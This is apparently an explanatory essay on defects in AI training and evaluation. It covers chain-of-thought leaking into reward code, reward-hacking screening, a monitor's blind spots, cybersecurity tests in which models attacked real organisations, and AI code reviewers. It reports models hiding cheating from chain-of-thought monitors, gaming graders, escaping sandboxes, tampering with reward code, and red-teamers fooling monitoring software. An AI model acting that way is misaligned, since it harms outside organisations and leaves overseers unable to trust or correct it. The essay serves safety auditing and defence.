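Before cheating on a task, a model often writes in its chain of thought that it will, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought can then raise an alarm. If the reward code also reads the chain of thought and lowers the score when the model writes about cheating, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training may produce either result, and the monitor would raise no alarm in either case. A grader model that receives the whole transcript can have the same effect without any rule about reasoning, because it may mark an answer down when the reasoning looks careless or dishonest.

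thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's safety report on that model, in which the company says that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google's stated reason is to preserve its ability to monitor the chain of thought.

Developers can break such a rule by accident. Suppose they set a penalty for taking shortcuts, and the training setup also applies it to the model's written reasoning. If the model then mentions fewer shortcuts but keeps taking them, anyone who checks only its reasoning will think the penalty is working.

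A reviewer who read only the penalty code could easily approve it, since penalizing shortcuts is sensible. The mistake is in which text is passed to that code, so the reviewer would have to check the exact input to catch it.

### The leaks at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's training episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to score answers the way people would.

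The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted across at least three models. Anthropic discovered and reported it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's training environments.

Anthropic had an earlier warning from a separate error, which it disclosed when it released Opus 4.6. Redwood Research points out that this error had already exposed some of the model's chains of thought, in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

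The reasoning of an even earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had also been exposed, but apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to keep it out of the reward. A reviewer could hardly have called that a defect, because the code did not conflict with any clear decision.

Nobody knows how much harm the 8% leak did. Anthropic says the leak may have made Mythos Preview better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets, but isn't sure it had any significant effect. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents are not the main cause. The leaks are stronger evidence about Anthropic's processes than about its models. But Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so the company had probably put more care into other parts of its plan.

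### The graders at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar defect, in which some of its grader models could read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the error affected several released models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the problem after the affected runs were over, by building a system that automatically detects this kind of exposure and running it on past training runs.

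OpenAI then looked for damage and found none that was measurable. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not. A measure of how easily a monitor can read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded chains of thought and saw no substantial change in the properties it tested. All but one of those experiments exposed more samples to this kind of grading than the training of any released model had.

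Redwood, which saw a draft before publication, mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. For example, if GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those, that would be 15 episodes in every million. The average score would hardly change, but training runs are so large that the model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire. Redwood put the chance that training had taught the models to leave out something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

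A tool that finds exposed reasoning in old runs should also find it in a new run soon after the run starts, or in a short trial beforehand. If OpenAI had built the tool earlier, it probably could have caught the defect before it mattered.

### Changing only the reasoning

Besides reading a random sample of the reward code's inputs, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test for such leaks:

1. Take recorded training episodes, each with a task, the model's reasoning, its actions and its answer.
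2. Replace the reasoning with different text and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the reward code on the original and on the altered version, and compare the two scores.

If the reward code is a fixed script, any difference in score proves that the reasoning reached it. If the grader is a model, its score may differ between two runs on the same input, so the tester also has to run the original twice to measure that variation.

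The number of episodes the test needs depends on how much the grader's scores vary on the same input. Suppose a grader marks out of ten and its scores on the same input have a standard deviation of one point. If changing the reasoning moves the score by one point on average, about 16 pairs of scores give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it moves the score by a tenth of a point, the same chance of detection requires about 1,600 pairs.

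Testers should include some replacement reasoning that a grader would be likely to punish, such as a plan to fake the result, because a grader that reacts only when a model admits to cheating will give the same score to two harmless pieces of reasoning.

The OpenAI case exposes a weakness in the test. Its graders could read the reasoning, but access to it made no clear difference to their scores. Redwood Research notes that rewording a grader's prompt may change its verdict in about 3% of cases, which would hide an effect of 1%. A test that waits for the score to move could therefore have passed these graders. Someone reading their inputs would have seen the chain of thought at once. The two checks would have had different chances against each of the leaks:

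| Leak | Reading 100 random inputs | Changing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 8% of episodes | Sample almost certain to include an exposed chain of thought | Good chance, if the reasoning affected the scores |
| Anthropic, under 0.01% of samples | Chance of about 1% at most | Good chance only if run on every environment |
| OpenAI, 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes | 78% chance that the sample includes one | Might fail, since the scores hardly moved |

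For the smallest leak, Redwood suggests that auditors pay special attention to the parts of training that most influence the final model, such as the end. A company could also put an unusual phrase into the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code receives. This would detect exposure even if the score did not change, and one test episode would be enough for each environment that handles every episode the same way.

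### Effort and hindsight

Redwood Research estimates that someone at Anthropic could have noticed the larger leak during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours' work, and that one person could have set up a process to catch most faulty environments before training with a couple of weeks' work. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, ordinary code review would have been a poor defence. Each reviewer would have seen one group's change, and a line that passes "the full transcript" to a grader looks harmless unless the reader knows what the transcript contains.

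The right check is easy to name once the defect is known. Before the leak, exposed reasoning was one of many things that might have been wrong with Anthropic's training. Redwood lists several others, such as training on material that resembles the company's safety tests, or failing to monitor a small part of the model's traffic. If a company wanted to rule out 50 such problems and each check took two person-weeks to set up, the total would be about two person-years, not counting maintenance. Redwood also concedes that the check is harder before a company has trained its first model with a set of environments, because it may not have a representative sample of episodes to read.

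The objection is fairly strong for Opus 4.6 and much weaker for Mythos Preview. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it had found the smaller error and so knew that chains of thought could leak into the reward. Whenever someone found an error that IBM had missed in the Space Shuttle software, IBM searched the rest of the software for similar ones. A search like that might have found the larger leak early enough to keep it out of at least part of Mythos Preview's training.

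Redwood's estimate of two person-weeks may also be too low. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software around them. The freeze dealt with many problems besides the leak, so the effort it took can't be compared directly with the estimate. But Anthropic says that tracing the leak revealed other faults in code that had grown messy over time, which a quick check for exposed reasoning would have left in place.

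### Anthropic's screening of its environments

Anthropic already had a review process before these incidents. It screens environments before training for openings for reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task, and for mismatches between what a prompt asks for and what the reward code scores. The company says it found and fixed many problems this way but missed some. It has not measured how effective the screening is, so the share of defects caught is unknown.

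Sometimes a defect became visible only in the model's behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments.

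By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide each flagged case, and problems arose faster than staff could fix them. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It put them back into use only after repairing them, and each had to be certified again.

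The 10% includes only what Anthropic found, and some of it may have been a backlog of known problems. Wang and colleagues' auditing tool reported a major issue in about a quarter of public benchmark tasks, but an environment can contain many tasks, so the two rates don't show whose code is better.

Anthropic later discovered that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. The whole process therefore has lower recall than the detector alone. If a detector flags 90% of faulty environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of those flags, the company removes only 72% of the faulty environments. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was tightening its rules for dismissing a flag. In inspection meetings, groups also sometimes dismiss correct reports.

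To test what happens when such defects stay in, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 of its own environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward code. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. All 80 environments were chosen for their faults, so the experiment does not show what a few such environments would do in a normal training mixture. It is still a good reason to treat a lenient grader in training as a safety problem.

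### A monitor that caught about 90% of known reward hacks

Anthropic's second line of defence is a monitor that reads episodes during training. Anthropic tested a key component of this monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, which amounts to a test with seeded defects. For about 90% of the hacks, the component detected the hack often enough that Anthropic would have rated it a severe issue if it had appeared in training. The component also reliably detected several datasets that researchers had previously shown to make models misbehave more widely.

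The hacks that it missed or caught unreliably were of four kinds:

| What the model did | Why it was hard to catch |
|---|---|
| Tried to use a tool in a way the tool did not support | The monitor classed it as inefficient use of the tool |
| Completed only the part of the task that would be graded, or looked for tasks with "free points" | The work it did do could look legitimate |
| Stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it | The monitor may need to know the right answer |
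| Used a hack that its instructions described as permissible | The monitor took the permission at face value |

Anthropic gave the reasons in the table, except those in the second and third rows, which are inferences. The permission in the last row was deliberate. Developers sometimes tell a model in training that a hack is allowed so that it doesn't learn to think of itself as a cheat.

Confident wrong answers matter most for graders, because accepting one produces a false pass. If the monitor is a model much like the grader, the same confident tone may lead both to accept the answer, and the second check will add little. A monitor that has the answer key or runs the submitted code would be less likely to make the same mistake.

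The 90% is the share of known types of hack that one component can detect, and new types may well be harder to catch. The figure also doesn't cover leaks of the chain of thought. When a model's reasoning has leaked to the reward code, the model may still behave normally in every episode, so a monitor looking for cheating would have nothing to flag.

### Cybersecurity tests with an open internet connection

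Another defect went unnoticed for at least half a year at several companies. Irregular, a firm that builds cybersecurity tests for AI companies, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a machine on a private network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

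Some of Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model broke into that company's systems in four runs. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In a third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the incidents at the time, nor did the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach. Anthropic began searching for them only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 past runs. Within another day it had found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April.

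That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because the AI agent Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

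The defect also affected other companies. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google's Gemini entered three outside systems during a test in May 2026, and that Irregular attributed this to the same issue that had affected Anthropic and Meta. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Google learned of it in July, when Irregular reviewed its tests after the Hugging Face disclosure. Three large AI companies had thus used the same supplier's environments without discovering the open connection. Having several clients adds little independent review if each assumes that the supplier has already checked.

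This defect would have been easier to catch in advance than most, though perhaps not by reading code. The prompt was clear, and the fault was in a connection that each company could believe was the other's responsibility, much like the errors between the Shuttle's two programs. Someone could have tried to open a public website from inside the test, but that might not have caught every case, because the model that published the malicious package reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise. Anthropic says the companies should have checked every path to the internet before the tests began. It now asks its partners to verify the setup before each evaluation and to have a model try to escape under close supervision.

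Reading a few transcripts afterwards would probably not have turned up an attack. With six known cases among 141,006 runs, a random sample of 100 had less than a 1% chance of including one. It would have been better to look for the open connection, which existed whether or not a model used it and could have shown up in network logs. But Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by other companies. It had generally waited until afterwards to check those transcripts, and then checked only a sample.

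Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. A separate set, which reads chains of thought after a run, missed the malicious package. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true. Anthropic's first public account had also relied on what the models wrote, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models. Anthropic withdrew that judgement after finding that the model had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real.

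## Tests of AI systems as code reviewers

AI companies already use AI models to check code that nobody has time to read, as Anthropic does with its training environments. An AI model can review a 300-line grader in minutes, and a company can have it review every change. The model's value as a reviewer still depends on its recall, its precision, and whether it misses the same defects as whoever wrote the code.

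### What an AI reviewer reads and returns

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. It returns comments that each point to a line and describe a problem. This method is fast, but the model has to infer what the rest of the program does without seeing it. A more elaborate reviewer works in a sandbox with a copy of the whole project, where it can open other files and run the code.

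OpenAI compared two designs when it built a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many important comments but also raised many false alarms, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Given the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved its performance further.

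A reviewer that ran the invented grader on a broken answer could see it record a pass. But AI reviewers don't often run code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the best reviewer it tested, Claude Opus 5, ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching. Some reviewers also treated misleading comments in the code as accurate. Instructions that encouraged more exploration improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents together improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

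### When a comment is worth making

An AI reviewer will suspect many problems that it isn't sure about. If it reports all of them, its recall rises and its precision falls. OpenAI's reviewer should comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost, which Trębacz and colleagues express as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, that a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes because the developer takes the next comment less seriously, and that a real defect would take two hours to sort out later. If the reviewer is 50% sure of a defect, the comment saves an expected 0.5 × 120 − 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 minutes. If it is 20% sure, the expected saving is 0.2 × 120 − 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should not post the comment. The break-even point is about 21%.

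OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. That makes sense for ordinary code, but if a bug in a grader would take a week of work to fix after the company has published the score, the break-even point in the example falls to just over 1%. Default settings therefore probably report too few findings for graders and reward code. Users of OpenAI's reviewer can change the defaults with written instructions, from reporting only critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

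### OpenAI's figures from everyday use

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes.

These percentages don't measure recall, because they leave out every defect the reviewer failed to mention. One reviewer of code with 1,000 defects might make 100 comments, of which developers act on 50. Another might make 1,000 comments on the same code, of which developers act on 500. Both score 50%, but the second may have found ten times as many defects. The percentages also measure precision only roughly, since a developer may accept a pointless suggestion to save time or ignore a correct one.

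OpenAI measured recall separately, on known problems in its own code. The reviewer found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in code written by people, and the share for Codex's code fell faster when the reviewer had less time to think. The reviewer may overlook Codex's mistakes because both use the same underlying model, but those mistakes may also be harder for anyone to spot. The known problems came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed. The test therefore left out anything the earlier reviewer had missed, so recall on all defects is probably lower for both kinds of code.

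### Recall on real and hidden bugs

Yang and colleagues avoided that problem by using bugs that people had found. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code. Each change introduced a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewer gets the project as it stood at the time, is not told that there is a bug, and succeeds if one of its top five comments describes the bug.

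Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source projects, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. The second figure is more useful to a team that already has human reviewers, because it suggests that an AI reviewer would catch many of the bugs they miss.

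On the company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. More of the bugs in that code depended on project knowledge that was not in the diff, and the models could not have seen the code in training. An AI company's graders are also private, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well models would review them. CRBugBench counts only one known bug per change, so it doesn't show how many of the models' other comments were false alarms.

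False alarms are common when the protection against a fault is outside the code. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some code looks open to attack but is safe, for example because a network rule blocks the attack. The 12 models that Amazon's cloud division tested struggled with false positives. Amazon had removed the samples that models found easy, so ordinary code should produce fewer false positives. An AI reviewer of an evaluation sandbox has the same problem if it can't see the network settings.

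*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports much lower recall. The test used 110 short Python programs, written by an AI model, that passed the tests the model could see but failed a set of hidden ones. A grader that its author has already tried on a few answers is similar, since the easy defects are gone. An AI reviewer from a different company found 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. Over the eight readings, it also objected to 16.0% of correct programs.

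If the eight readings had been independent, they would have found about 60% of the defects. They found about 30%, and the theory of easy and hard defects predicts such a shortfall. Many of the misses were largely due to unclear tasks. Reviewers from three model families never flagged 57 of the programs, and two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written task did not make clear what the program should do.

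### Planted errors in research papers

The highest recall figures come from tests on research papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI reviewers on CRED, a benchmark of errors in economics papers that estimate the effect of a policy such as a tax or subsidy. The errors can be in the data, the statistical method or the reported results. When a paper had a single planted error, the best models found it about 30% of the time in early 2025 and five times out of six by February 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found it 99% of the time. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

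The 99% has no matching precision figure, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5. In a similar study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 of 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in published AI papers, a precision of 83%. Those were objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and calculations, which are easier to confirm than a doubtful choice of method.

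Recall on CRED fell when a paper contained several errors, which is probably the usual case. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that the same researchers ran an AI verifier on 1,000 AI-written papers and found errors in every one, with at least one severe error in 842. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person should check. A team that reviews a grader with AI should therefore repeat the review after fixing the first defects, even if the model stated high confidence that its first report was complete.

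In 2008, human reviewers found 27% of the errors that researchers had planted in three papers on clinical trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 recently found 96% of them, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. The comparison is uneven because nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper. An AI model keeps looking, which is an advantage in a long and dull review.

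### Machine-learning and evaluation code

Few tests use machine-learning code, and their results are less impressive than CRED's. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an AI auditor on machine-learning projects that AI agents had carried out. Some projects had data leakage, in which test data influences training and inflates the score. Others misused metrics by reporting whichever one looked best.

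| Fault | What the auditor read | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Paper only | 47% | 56% |
| Data leakage | Paper, logs and code | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | Paper only | 42% | 44% |
| Metric misuse | Paper, logs and code | 76% | 29% |

The auditor did slightly worse than a coin toss when given only the paper. An outside reviewer who receives a company's evaluation report without the code and logs may not do much better.

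Reviewers can detect some leakage by reading a paper. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports that every model tested identified leakage in a published gesture-recognition study, where near-perfect scores were a strong clue. The test used only this one flawed paper and no sound ones, so it doesn't show how often the models would report leakage where there was none.

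Dong also tested scientific programs, each of which carried out one step of a larger problem, and found that the results depended heavily on how the task was described. When the instructions began with the whole problem, the AI reviewer flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones over eight readings, sometimes objecting that a step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions told the reviewer to check only the step, these figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. A reviewer of a grader would similarly need to know which part of the harness the grader is responsible for.

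Dong's study includes a small but direct example of AI review finding defects in an evaluation. In one part, an AI reviewer checked 74 scientific reports that were meant to be free of faults and objected to 12 of them. Eight of the objections were correct, because the test material had defects such as a wrong unit label. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have treated the evaluator's mistakes as the reviewer's.

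### Errors that models share

The largest measurements of errors that AI models share come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are closely related or both very accurate. Two versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The link with accuracy suggests that companies may not avoid shared errors by combining the best models.

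In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Telling which model is right about a legal question requires knowing the law, whereas a code reviewer's claim that a crash counts as a pass is easy to test. A team can therefore collect every model's reports on the code and check them instead of taking a vote.

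*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly measured how often AI reviewers find the same defects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted 150 errors in them. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. Of the errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found, both found 41%. Separate sessions of Claude overlapped more, at 52%.

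One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. This supports using a different model for the second review, but part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The smallest Gemini model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a different model is useful as a second reviewer only if it is also capable.

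### Bias towards a model's own work

A model may also be too lenient about faults it notices in its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models more often failed to report that an action was risky or wrong when it appeared in their own earlier turn of a conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling the model that the action was its own did not have this effect.

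Starting a new session for the review may not improve it much by itself. In Song's experiment, Claude's combined score for recall and precision was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the material, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When an AI model seems to favour its own code, it is sometimes responding to style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own programs to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. No significant preference remained after the researchers removed differences in style. The models were choosing between two programs, so the result applies more to AI judges that compare answers than to reviewers that look for bugs.

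Review by a different model can make code worse if the reviewer is allowed to edit it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 revise each other's solutions to programming problems. Claude's review raised the share of working Codex solutions by 18 percentage points, compared with 13 when Codex reviewed its own. But Codex's review made Claude's solutions significantly worse, because a reviewer can break a correct program while editing it. It is safer to have an AI reviewer report defects in a grader and have someone confirm each one before changing the code.

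### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and most of their comments concern style and small improvements rather than deep bugs. Agents can read the whole project, run its tests and review every change at once. When agents also write the code, human reviewers can't keep up and start approving whatever looks right and passes the tests, which gives a false sense of safety. Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review each change and call in a person only if the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

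Records of everyday review support part of this argument, since approval and discussion of a change did not reliably predict fewer later defects. The evidence that agents are good enough is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on scores from SWE-bench, which measure how well agents write code rather than review it, and the benchmark's tests have many faults. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a study by the research organisation METR, which asked four maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written repairs. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests, in some cases because the repair did not fix the bug. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and a good AI reviewer might have rejected the same repairs, but the study shows that code that passes tests still needs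 some kind of review.

Knowledge of the code's purpose is harder to replace. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed programs that rested on a wrong assumption, along with correct programs for the same requests. The lenient reviewers, which included four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong programs than for correct ones. The experiment included no human reviewers, so colleagues with the same information might have done no better. Anyone who knows what the team intended has an advantage, and can write that intention down for an AI reviewer.

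A person working with an AI reviewer may also find fewer defects than they would alone if they rely too much on the AI. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. Suppose a person working alone finds 50 of 100 defects, and an AI reviewer finds 30. If their misses are independent and the person reads as carefully as before, they find 65 together. If the person skims the code because the AI has already checked it, and finds only a tenth of the remaining defects, the total is 37, fewer than the person found alone. If the AI reviewer found 72 defects, the total would be about 75 even with the same skimming. Relying too much on the AI is therefore most dangerous when the AI reviewer is weak and people overestimate it.

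Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had drawn their attention to the places the AI commented on. A person who reads the code before seeing the AI's report would avoid this, much as separate reading avoids some of the losses of inspection meetings.

Monperrus acknowledges that automatic approval leaves nobody clearly responsible when a change causes harm, and that someone could hide instructions in code to make an AI reviewer approve it. No complete defence against such instructions exists. He would keep human oversight for high-risk changes, for regulated code that a named person must answer for, and for code whose requirements no agent has been given. Many graders and monitors at AI companies would fall into the first or last group, so even his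 argument doesn't justify leaving their review entirely to agents.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can rule out defects that any reviewer, human or AI, might miss. The developer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI model writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step. If the proof passes, the program meets the specification for every input it covers, including rare ones that nobody thought to test. Carelessness or bias in writing the proof doesn't matter, because the checker would reject a faulty step.

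If the specification is wrong, however, a valid proof shows only that the code meets the wrong specification. If the specification for the invented grader were "record a pass exactly when the test output does not contain FAILED", the proof would succeed and the crash bug would remain. If it also required every test to have run, the proof would fail and expose the bug. But even a corrected grader relies on the test program's output to determine which tests ran, so the proof still depends on an assumption about that program.

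Dong's study shows the same limitation in simpler automatic checks. One check verified that every number in a scientific report matched its source file. It caught all 49 reports in which the two disagreed and none of the 25 in which someone had written the same wrong result everywhere. An AI reviewer caught 23 of those 25, often by working out the result itself, although no one had specified that particular error. It also raised false alarms, which the automatic check did not.

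Proof works best for the parts of a harness with a clear rule, such as counting every task exactly once in the average or preventing a model's answer from overwriting the tests. It doesn't help much in deciding whether an essay is good or whether a repair solves a user's problem, because nobody can state those conditions exactly. AI has made proofs much easier to write, which leaves reviewers more time for the specification. The specification is usually shorter than the code, and someone who knows what the evaluation is meant to measure can check it without being a programmer, provided it comes with an equivalent plain-language version.

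## Outside reviews of AI companies' evaluations and monitoring

A reviewer can find only the defects that are visible in the material they receive. Suppose an AI company asks an outsider to check Model A's result on the invented grader, which counts crashes as passes. The company's written report would give a score of 75%, and a list of results would show 150 passes. Neither would give the outsider a reason to object. With transcripts, an outsider who read ten of the passing answers at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one that had crashed the test program. With the grader itself, the outsider could submit a broken answer and see it pass.

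Most published reviews of AI companies have started from a written argument. For some later reviews, companies also provided internal documents, interviews or transcripts. Outsiders have tested a company's monitoring software from the inside in very few public cases. It is also hard to find any published review in which outsiders say they read a company's private graders or reward code line by line, so nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of how many defects that code contains.

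### Tests of monitoring software

The clearest cases are two three-week tests, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. At Anthropic, a METR staff member attacked part of the software that the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee ran a similar test at OpenAI, and METR published those results in October. Both tests found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

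At Anthropic, the researcher played the role of a misbehaving AI model. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The notes correspond roughly to a model's chain of thought, so this conclusion depends on how well monitors can read that reasoning.

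These results resemble those of the first thorough review of Voatz's code, which also found problems quickly. However, the researchers were looking for ways to defeat the monitors, and someone doing that could easily overlook an accidental fault, such as a monitor that receives empty files from one part of the company.

### Redwood's review of OpenAI's account

After OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had been reading chains of thought, it sent Redwood Research an early draft of its public explanation. Redwood worked from the draft and from discussions with OpenAI staff. At first it struggled to assess key claims because the draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then edited the post to answer all of Redwood's most important questions and address the most important criticisms.

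For commercial reasons, OpenAI did not disclose the amount of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which graders score the model's attempts. Redwood considered the amount the most important fact missing from the post, because an effect too small for OpenAI to measure could still change the model if training repeated it often enough.

To illustrate this, Redwood guessed that the whole run used ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). If the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training and the reasoning changed its verdict 1% of the time, the changed verdicts would cover up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI staff knew the real total and could have used it in this calculation.

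Redwood also explained how much its broad agreement with OpenAI depended on trust. It wrote that readers who assume the missing details would support OpenAI will find the post very reasonable, while those who ignore every claim without published evidence will find it somewhat weaker. Redwood called the post "absolutely not convincing" for readers who assume that OpenAI reported selectively to reach a comforting conclusion.

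A reviewer who sees only the analyses a company chose to describe can't rule out selective reporting, however carefully they read. Redwood did not accuse OpenAI of selective reporting, but it suggested one figure that would help: the average difference in reward between graders with access to the reasoning and graders without it, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Letting a reviewer choose random training records and calculate the figure independently would help more.

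The review made the public account more complete, but it did not find the original defect. OpenAI's own detection tool had already done that.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that models then in use would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

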